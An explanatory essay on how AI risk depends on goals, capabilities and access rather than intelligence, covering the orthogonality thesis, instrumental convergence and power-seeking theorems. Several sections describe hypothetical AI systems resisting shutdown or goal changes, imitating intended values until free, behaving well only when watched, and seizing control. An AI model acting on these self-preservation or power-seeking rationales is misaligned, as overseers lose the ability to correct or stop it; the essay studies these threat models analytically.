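# How risk from AI systems depends on goals and capabilities rather than intelligence alone

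## Intelligence, goals, capabilities and access: how they combine into risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that requires thought when people do it, such as translating a text or writing software. Risk from AI is the possibility that these systems contribute to serious harm. The harm may be local, as when an attacker uses an AI system to break into a company's network. The most extreme risk is existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

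Two AI systems can be equally intelligent but not equally dangerous, although public discussion often assumes that a more intelligent system is more dangerous. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace a system's effects to its abilities, the actions its operators allow, the people who use it and the safeguards around it. General intelligence affects the system's abilities but does not determine the other three.

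### A measure of intelligence that leaves the goal open

Psychologists have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) condensed many of these definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their agent can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person at a keyboard. In current writing on AI, "agent" usually means an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions, mostly with tools. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and it returns observations and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

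One of their examples is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins the coins. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. To get from one game to intelligence in general, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's success over all games of this kind:

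$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's whole way of choosing actions, and Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never give more than 1 in total reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. A ten-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit environment has a weight of about one millionth.

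Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at championship level, gets a very low score. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in any other. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights are also disputable. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. For the study of risk, it matters more that the goal enters from outside, through the reward, and that the sum covers every computable way of assigning rewards. Whether an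 environment rewards curing a disease or spreading one makes no difference to the score. Υ therefore measures how well an agent achieves the goals it is given, but not which goals it will have outside the test.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated this separation as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from his comparison of intelligence and final goals to two axes at right angles. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. His standard example is an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of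 paperclips.

Bostrom's hedges are part of the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also confines the claim to logical possibility, which does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system whatever goal they liked, let alone that a harmful goal is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the modest claim of possibility to a much stronger claim about how probable hostile AI is. The criticism is fair wherever someone cites the thesis alone as evidence of danger. The thesis does remove a reason for comfort, the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine must also be a good one.

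A chess engine, for example, searches through possible continuations, scores the outcomes and picks the move that leads to the best result it can force. Reversing the sign of the result, so that a loss counts as +1 and a win as −1, makes the engine play to lose without reducing its search depth or skill.

Hobbyists have built engines roughly like this. Birchfield (2021), in *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, told a chess forum about Badfish, a modified version of the strong engine Stockfish. A member replied that he could not even draw against Andworst, an inverted engine he remembered, because it always lost. The chess site Lichess hosts a similar bot, WorstFish, and challenges visitors to lose to it.

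H. G. Muller, another forum member, warned that to make an engine play to lose, one should reverse the value of the game's result but leave the engine's evaluation of positions mostly unchanged. An engine that just throws away its pieces cannot make an unwilling opponent win. A skilful loser first captures nearly all of the opponent's pieces, then uses its own to force the opponent to give checkmate. Uri Blass demonstrated the method against a program that moves at random and got himself mated on move 65. Playing to win and playing to lose therefore call for the same moves for much of the game. This is a small example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, in which very different final goals can make the same intermediate goals useful.

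Alexander and Hutter (2021) worked out the formal counterpart in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They let environments give punishments (negative rewards) and defined a "dual" for every agent, which acts as the original would if it confused rewards with punishments. The dual is as good at collecting punishments as the original is at collecting rewards. With a suitable choice of the programming language behind K, the dual's score is the original's with the sign reversed, and an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. Alexander and Hutter compare the dual to someone who answers every question on a true-or-false test wrongly, which is as hard as answering every question correctly. They suggest that the absolute value of Υ is an equally valid measure of intelligence, and closer to Bostrom's idea of it. A system may therefore score poorly on a task because it is incompetent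 or because it is competent at something else.

### Does the argument for existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept each premise on a charitable reading, but argue that the two can't be combined because they use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, at human level or above, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

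Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to outwit humanity would need the general's ability to step back from its task, and could then also question its final goal and find it worthless. They imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. Those who warn of existential risk expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

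Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but to replace it, the machine would need a standard by which another goal is better, and the standard it has is its present goal. Asked whether it should protect ecosystems instead, a paperclip maximiser would work out which choice yields more paperclips, and in most situations it would keep its current goal. The Go program can likewise consider the idea that something matters more than Go, but it would judge the idea by the only goal it pursues and conclude that it is false.

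An AI can sometimes have reason to change its goal. Häggström describes a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless a paperclip maximiser adopts a new goal, and offers a mountain of paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser would then switch. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment, while the weak version holds that each pairing is compatible in some environment. Such blackmail counts against only the strong version.

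Häggström makes the larger concession that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. He also admits that his assumption of stable final goals is partly circular. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, concedes less. He reads the philosophical doctrine that moral judgement brings motivation with it as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine declared killing wrong and went on killing, the doctrine would imply that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

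Häggström and Dung have the stronger argument about whether great ability and arbitrary goals can be combined, because being able to reconsider a goal gives an agent no motive to change it. The objection has more force against the claim that the systems people actually build will combine them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* argues that large language models, which learn from human text, absorb knowledge and values together, because a good answer usually has to be both correct and acceptable. Dung, by contrast, points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train such a system on almost any reward, including a pointless one, but he leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce competence across the whole range of real-world tasks.

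Even Müller and Cannon grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Assessing that kind of damage requires knowing more about a system than how intelligent it is.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna advises, "When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence". *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, quotes her with approval. A capability is a specific thing that a system can do when someone sets it up to perform at its best. Some capabilities are narrow. CeSIA says the game-playing program AlphaZero outperforms all humans, but only on about 0.01% of cognitive tasks. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute directly to large-scale harm, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

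An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, such as break into a typical company network, even if it refuses every request to do so. Its propensity to break in is how readily it does so when it is able to, for example because a break-in would be the quickest way to finish a task. CeSIA describes propensities as what a model tends to do by default. An affordance is a tool, connection or resource through which a deployed system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, a stolen password or money to rent servers. A model has the same capabilities in a sealed laboratory as in a company's live systems, but its affordances differ.

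It also matters whose goal the harm serves. A system's goal is an outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not its designers intended it. If the system breaks into the network in pursuit of such a goal, and people can no longer reliably correct or stop it, they face a loss of control. If a criminal directs the break-in, it is misuse. The software and the damage may be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Misuse is harder if the system refuses harmful requests and the developer checks who its customers are, but neither measure does much about a system whose own goal leads it to break in. Sienicki and Sienicki add that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and that it requires little autonomy, meaning action over many steps without human approval. Accidents and careless deployment can also cause harm that no person or system aimed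 at.

### A worked example

A rough model of AI risk can adapt the detective's scheme of means, motive and opportunity. "Means" is the chance that a system would succeed at a harmful act if it tried with the access it needed. "Inclination", which replaces motive, is the chance that it tries when it can. "Opportunity" is the chance that its deployment gives it the access. The numbers below are invented.

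| System | Means | Inclination | Opportunity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very able, closely confined | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Less able, widely connected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The less able system is a hundred times as likely to cause the harm. Its lower ability reduces that likelihood by less than a factor of two, while the differences in inclination and opportunity together increase it by a factor of 180.

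The product is only a schema, because the factors are not independent. Customers give more capable systems more access, and a system good enough at hacking might obtain access that nobody gave it. Operators reduce access when they notice a bad inclination. Multiplying the average of each factor can therefore misstate the risk. Suppose half the copies of the less capable system have the inclination and opportunity values from its row of the table, and the other half have the confined system's values for both. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of about 0.026 per copy, but the true figure is about 0.045 because the copies with the stronger inclination also have more opportunity.

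The product also leaves out scale and severity. A thousand independent deployments of the very able system would bring the chance of at least one success to about 59%. If a success by that system did a hundred times as much damage as one by the other, the two would have equal expected harm per deployment. The meaning of a factor also depends on the case. Under misuse, for example, most of the inclination belongs to the user. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal multiplication of capability, autonomy and access on similar grounds, since the importance of each depends on how the harm comes about.

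People who agree on all these distinctions still disagree about where most of the danger lies. Some place it in intelligence itself, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find the means and create the opportunities to pursue almost any goal at people's expense. Others place it in goals and autonomy, and consider even a highly intelligent system fairly safe if it doesn't pursue its own aims for long stretches without supervision. A third group focuses on particular capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, because these can enable a catastrophe even if the system isn't broadly intelligent and has no goals of its own. A fourth group considers access and deployment most important, because a system can do harm only through the tools, permissions and users that connect it to the world.

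## The view that any sufficiently intelligent system is dangerous

In the model of means, inclination and opportunity, a very able system can still be safe if its operators confine it closely and it has little inclination to do harm. People who place the danger in intelligence itself reply that great ability also increases opportunity and inclination. A sufficiently intelligent system could create its own opportunities, for example by finding flaws in the software that confines it or by persuading its guards to let it out. They also claim that almost any goal, pursued with enough skill, gives a system reason to take control away from people. The system's goal, whether making paperclips or proving theorems, would then matter only below some level of ability.

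Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without causing any such harm. The proof shows that a very hard problem may need far fewer resources than Minsky's story suggests, but it doesn't refute the story, which concerns a machine with the power to take over the planet.

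### Why very different goals favour the same steps

Steve Omohundro (2008) set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the thesis of instrumental convergence. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will show unless its designers counteract it, so the word implies no feelings. The argument starts from an agent that has a final goal and chooses the plan it expects to serve that goal best.

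Such an agent usually has reason to keep running. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it if someone switches the robot off, so even this modest errand gives it a reason to stay on. The agent also usually has reason to keep its goal, because it would judge any replacement by the goal it has now, as Häggström argued against Müller and Cannon. Money, energy, computing power, better technology and better reasoning help with nearly any project.

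The system could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, because they can switch it off or rewrite its goal, and they use energy and materials that it could use. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

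Intelligence matters most at the last step. A weak system may have all the same reasons to resist its operators, but it would fail, so cooperating serves its goal better. A system that expects to win has no such reason to cooperate, so its good behaviour while it was weak is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong.

The thesis covers most goals and situations, but exceptions are easy to find. As Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes exceptions where other agents' actions depend on what an agent's goals are, as in Häggström's case of the blackmailed paperclip maximiser. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and denies that rationality requires an agent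 to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. The natural reply is that an agent that plans ahead can foresee the change while it still has the old goal, and that goal will usually give it a reason to prevent the change.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. These have a finite list of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies do under most reward functions.

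The simplest case is a fork. On one branch the agent shuts down and remains in that state for good. On the other it stays on and can settle in any of n further states. Give each of the n + 1 states a reward by independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward heads for the state with the highest reward, and each state is equally likely to be that one. Therefore

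$$P(\text{the best outcome requires staying on}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If staying on leads to one possible outcome, the probability that a random goal favours staying on is 1/2. With four outcomes it is 4/5, and with 99 it is 99%. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent valuing survival. Most random goals favour staying on only because it leads to many outcomes, while shutdown leads to one.

The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. A goal that clearly favours shutdown might give a reward of 10 for being off and rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the other four states. There are 120 ways to distribute these rewards among the five states. In 24 of them the 10 stays on shutdown, and in the other 96 it moves to a state that requires staying on, which again gives 4/5. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for forks whose branches lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains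 a copy of the other, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game at once while survival leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

They also defined power as the average ability to achieve goals:

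$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here s is the agent's present state, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. V* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The expectation averages over reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that leads directly to four states in which the agent can remain has a power of 4/5, the average of the highest of four draws. (That this equals the probability above is special to the uniform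 distribution.)

An action that gains more power is not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. This is possible because power measures how good the best outcome is on average, while the theorem concerns how often an action is optimal.

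The result rests on strong assumptions. It requires a finite environment, an agent that can see the environment's full state, and an exactly optimal policy. The agent must also care about the long run, because one that looks only at the next step has no reason to value options it would use later. Most importantly, the result counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They add that developers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them blindly.

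### From random goals to the goals of real systems

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He calls the agent Sia and distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates, that resources would help Sia if she had them and that she is likely to pursue them. The first may be true, but it doesn't establish the second, because pursuing resources has drawbacks and can fail. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow with his projects, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire.

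Gallow proves that in a one-off choice, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options. Biases appear only when Sia has three or more options or faces a sequence of choices. Gallow finds that she then leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Sia's survival may even leave more to chance if she disrupts everything around her. She may also care about more than final results. If she most desires to calculate the digits of π, she may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity.

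The best reply is that comparing options in pairs misses the effect. At the fork above, shutdown is as likely to beat any particular one of the four other states as to lose to it, but staying on is still the better choice four times out of five because it keeps all four available. Many plans can also begin with the same step, such as acquiring better technology, even if no plan is favoured over another. Gallow replied to commenters who pressed this point that much depends on how an agent handles a series of decisions. If it picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it in effect makes a one-off choice. He was not confident what random desires would lead an agent to do in the commenters' case if it instead decided afresh at each step. Gallow had already conceded part of the point with his third bias, though the choice with more options later need not be the one that gains resources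 or control over people.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more support for convergence, though it is still limited. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with the wider range. If that range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

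Most real positions can't be ranked in this way, because which one gives an agent more power depends on the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any outcome it likes and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the others equally will choose the first option, since the second leaves at least a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that cares about getting one particular outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

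The ranking problem shrinks when absolute power is within reach. An agent with almost any goal would want the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to gain that power. The theory therefore predicts most about the systems at issue in the intelligence view, those strong enough to aim at control of the world, and much less about agents that live among many rivals of similar strength. An agent can also have power over outcomes without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings of a shared pizza, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

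These results all start from ignorance about an agent's goals, whereas developers choose the training. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) contends that the argument depends entirely on the step from most possible goals to the goals of trained systems. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean it is mere luck that he isn't one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more ways to rearrange the values in favour of crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

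Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how the world is divided into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 96 states and staying awake offers four, the same independent draws give a 96% probability that the agent prefers Dreamland. A defender can answer that any sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we can no longer predict what an agent will do by counting states, and that count was the reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

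Even if an AI system tends to seek power, that tendency would have to be extreme to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The conclusion that humanity permanently loses control follows only if an agent values power so much, or people so little, that no such concern stops it.

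Tarsney answers that before people release a superhuman agent, they need to be very confident that it won't seek power. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. If alignment (giving a system the goals its developers intend) is difficult, developers can't be sure that training has removed a default tendency to seek power. Even a 50% chance that the first such agent seeks power would be alarming. This is a good reason for caution, but it depends on alignment being difficult, which Tarsney leaves open. The theorems describe what to expect from an agent whose goals are completely unknown, so the argument needs a further claim about training before it applies to a trained agent.

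### What training for hard tasks might produce

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make such a claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system by adjusting it towards whatever gets good results. On hard tasks, good results come from noticing obstacles, finding ways around them and not giving up. A system with those habits acts as if it wants to succeed, whether or not it has any feelings about success. So training a system only for competence also makes it behave as if it wants things.

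Developers don't get to choose what an AI system wants. Training rewards behaviour, and many different internal goals can produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. On this account, the goals of a trained system are not random, but they are still unlikely to be the ones its developers intended. If the system were also capable enough to do without people, it would be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the tendency for many different goals to give a system reasons to acquire resources and prevent interference.

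Small experiments have shown the mechanism. Thorstad describes a game-playing agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. In new levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that training on a broad range of text makes this kind of mistake much less likely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim is to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave good moral reasons.

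His exchange answers an older worry that a machine would take its instructions literally because it didn't understand what people meant. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept that an advanced system would know what people want but doubt that it would care. A correct answer to a moral question shows knowledge but not concern, because a system that had learned only which answers people approve of would give the same answer. Experiments on what models do when they have real opportunities to act are more direct evidence of whether they care.

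*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a short public document dated 14 September 2026, makes the same claim about training. Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, identifies its author as Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. Selsam, who has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, does not think that everything called AI is dangerous. He thinks some computational processes could speed up science, while others, once started, would steer the world beyond human control. Many earlier approaches to AI became bounded, harmless tools. He had expected language models to do the same, but no longer does.

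His argument has two premises. The empirical one is that models, and groups of them, develop unintended goals during training and often do extreme things to achieve them. He cites a wave of incidents with rogue AI agents in 2026, in which some agents sacrificed themselves to benefit the group, though no developer had trained them to do so. The logical premise is that the ability to overpower humanity would give models many new and undesirable ways to achieve their unintended goals. He concludes that if a powerful model ever realises that people no longer constrain it, nobody should be confident that it will stay within the intended bounds.

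The logical premise is hard to dispute, since it is only that more power brings more options, some of them bad. Together the premises support a lack of confidence, but Selsam also makes the stronger claim that unconstrained models would "probably" destroy humanity. That claim requires the unintended goals to be extreme enough to make the worst options attractive, which depends on how well the incidents so far represent future systems. His best guess is that the outcome would be runaway industrialisation, because developers train these models to solve very hard problems and run huge engineering projects.

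Selsam expects little help from further tests. He argues that as models become better at recognising when people are watching them, they will behave well in every test whether or not they are safe. If that is true, good behaviour is less reassuring, and watching how models behave can't settle his dispute with people who think training works roughly as intended.

Selsam's definitions fit poorly with the idea that intelligence itself is the danger. He writes that intelligence could be defined as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into competence, and by that measure language models lag far behind people. He still considers them dangerous because their ability to steer the world keeps growing. In his view, the danger comes from broad competence, regardless of how much data it took to produce.

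### Weaker agents, closer values and shorter horizons

Grace doubts that a broadly competent system must pursue a goal relentlessly. The argument for convergence works best for an agent that always does whatever maximises some fixed measure of value. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculations are too large. Grace describes a wide range of systems between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser, which she calls pseudo-agents. They push towards an outcome without seizing every chance to bring it about. An AI that makes strategic plans for the supermarket chain Walmart could behave like someone trying to make the company profitable, without building technology to manipulate everybody's brain. She expects buyers to prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. *The Evolutionary Origin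 of Values* draws on biology to argue similarly that evolved agents have no single goal that determines all the others, and that truly intelligent machines would need the same flexibility.

Yudkowsky and Soares's account of training offers the best reply. Buyers may dislike a ruthless system, but they also want one that finishes difficult work, and the persistence this requires moves it along Grace's range towards the maximiser. Grace herself remarks that humans are alarming enough despite being far from perfect maximisers. One of her signs of a safe future has also held up poorly. She wrote in 2022 that if her argument was right, most demand might be for systems that simply turn an input into an output, such as image generators, but by 2026 developers were running swarms of agents on long technical tasks. Her more basic point still stands, though. An argument can't show that pressure towards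 goal-directedness will lead to disaster unless it estimates how strong that pressure is and how much goal-directedness disaster requires.

Grace next argues that a small error in training an AI's values might do no great harm. People's values differ too, and most people don't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks terribly wrong, yet AI image generators hardly ever omit the nose. They learn from many examples and end up close to the real thing, and perhaps AI systems could learn values in the same way.

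Grace acknowledges a weakness in her analogy with image generators. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and imitates the intended values until it is free to pursue others, in which case its values could be almost anything. Anybody can look at a generated picture and see whether the nose is there, but people see only an agent's behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. How often training produces a system that imitates the intended values in this way is an empirical question.

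Grace also objects that taking over the world is a long project, which makes sense only for an agent that cares enough about the distant future. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't stop to raise money for better chess lessons. Turner and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, since the tendency it describes to keep options open depends on future rewards. Short-term goals would therefore remove much of the danger even from a very intelligent system. But Grace allows that developers may train long-term goals on purpose, or that such goals may arise by themselves. Anyone who wants an AI to run a project for months has a reason to give it longer-term goals.

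### A limit on general intelligence

If ability alone eventually makes a system dangerous, then shaping its goals, testing it for particular dangerous capabilities and restricting its access can only delay the danger. This view therefore implies limiting how generally capable AI may become. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful general systems. Selsam welcomes outside oversight and international coordination, but doubts that merely pacing development more carefully would limit the long-term risk. He thinks keeping AI below the level at which it could overpower people would be hard even if everyone on Earth agreed to it, and that many people will see well-behaved models and conclude that no limit is needed.

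Such a limit would not have to cover all AI. A program that plays chess or Go far better than any human could remain legal, because its skill gives it no general ability to steer the world. For general systems, regulators would need a measure that rises with overall competence, such as the computing power used in training or, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, how well a model predicts text. They would also have to give up some of the systems' benefits, since Selsam expects the same competence he fears to bring scientific breakthroughs. How low to set the limit depends on how training affects a system's goals. If any general system trained on hard enough tasks will seek power, the limit has to stop developers before they build one that could gain it. But if developers can usually get goals close to the ones they intend, the same limit would forgo those breakthroughs for little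 gain in safety.

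## The view that danger comes from goals and autonomy

The argument for instrumental convergence starts from an agent that has a goal. A robot fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on, but a program that only estimates how long the coffee will stay hot does not, however good its estimates are. People who think danger comes from goals and autonomy therefore think a system could reason better than any human and still be fairly safe if it pursued no goals of its own in the world. On this view, capping general intelligence would be the wrong limit, because much of what people want from it, such as scientific discoveries, may not require a system that acts.

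Goal-directedness and autonomy are separate properties, and a system can have much of one with little of the other. A chess engine that shows its best move to a player is strongly goal-directed, meaning that it uses its capabilities to pursue an outcome, but it has no autonomy because the player decides whether to make the move. A robotic mower is autonomous enough to work for weeks without supervision but does hardly any planning. Designers can therefore remove one property and keep the other, and the main proposals differ in which they remove.

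### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted possible AI designs into sovereigns, genies, oracles and tools. Suppose a health ministry wants fewer deaths from malaria. A sovereign given this open-ended goal would work on it for years, deciding for itself what to do. A genie would carry out one command, such as delivering mosquito nets to every household in a province, and then wait for the next. An oracle would only answer questions, such as which measures would save the most lives. A tool would be software with no goal of its own, such as a program that simulates how the disease spreads.

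A genie carries out one command at a time, so its operators can look for mistakes after each one, whereas a sovereign with a badly chosen goal would go on pursuing it. This gives little protection, because a powerful genie could do great damage before it finished a large command, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from cancelling the command halfway. An oracle does nothing but answer questions, so it can do harm only through the people who read its answers. But it could still have a goal and choose its answers to promote that goal. A tool has no goal, so it has no reason to deceive its users or resist being switched off.

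Bostrom doubted that powerful tools would be as safe as this suggests. To solve a hard problem, software has to search through many possible solutions, and a strong search can find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for AI that works as a tool rather than an agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his account, both agents and tools calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, finds the fastest route but doesn't steer the car.

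Karnofsky's tool therefore produces a plan but does not act on it. A badly specified quantity can't lead straight to a harmful act, since a driver who sees a route through a flooded street can ignore it. But this safeguard works only if the user understands the plan. Nobody could check a ten-thousand-step plan for redesigning a country's power grid the way a driver checks a route in a few seconds.

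In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could reach superhuman ability at every task without any single system that does everything. Many services would each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, within fixed limits on time and computing power. Some of them would develop new services, so AI progress could become automatic without an agent that rewrites itself.

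In Drexler's model, no single agent commands all these abilities in pursuit of a long-range goal. This removes the risk that such an agent turns them all against people, and customers can use one service to check another's work. The model's weak point is that someone could link services for planning, hacking and persuasion to a program with a long-term goal, and the collection could then behave like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

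### When the worry about power-seeking applies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out three conditions that a system must meet before his argument about power-seeking applies to it:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
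- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is superb at planning moves but meets neither of the other conditions. Skill at Go brings little power, and AlphaGo's model of the world contains only the board. An oracle could know more science than any human and accurately explain how coups succeed, but if it made no plans of its own, the argument would not apply to it either. Even a system that meets all three conditions might not seek power, because its objectives may give it no reason to. Carlsmith argues that a system lacking any one of them gives much less cause for this particular worry. He also expected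 strong incentives to build systems that meet all three.

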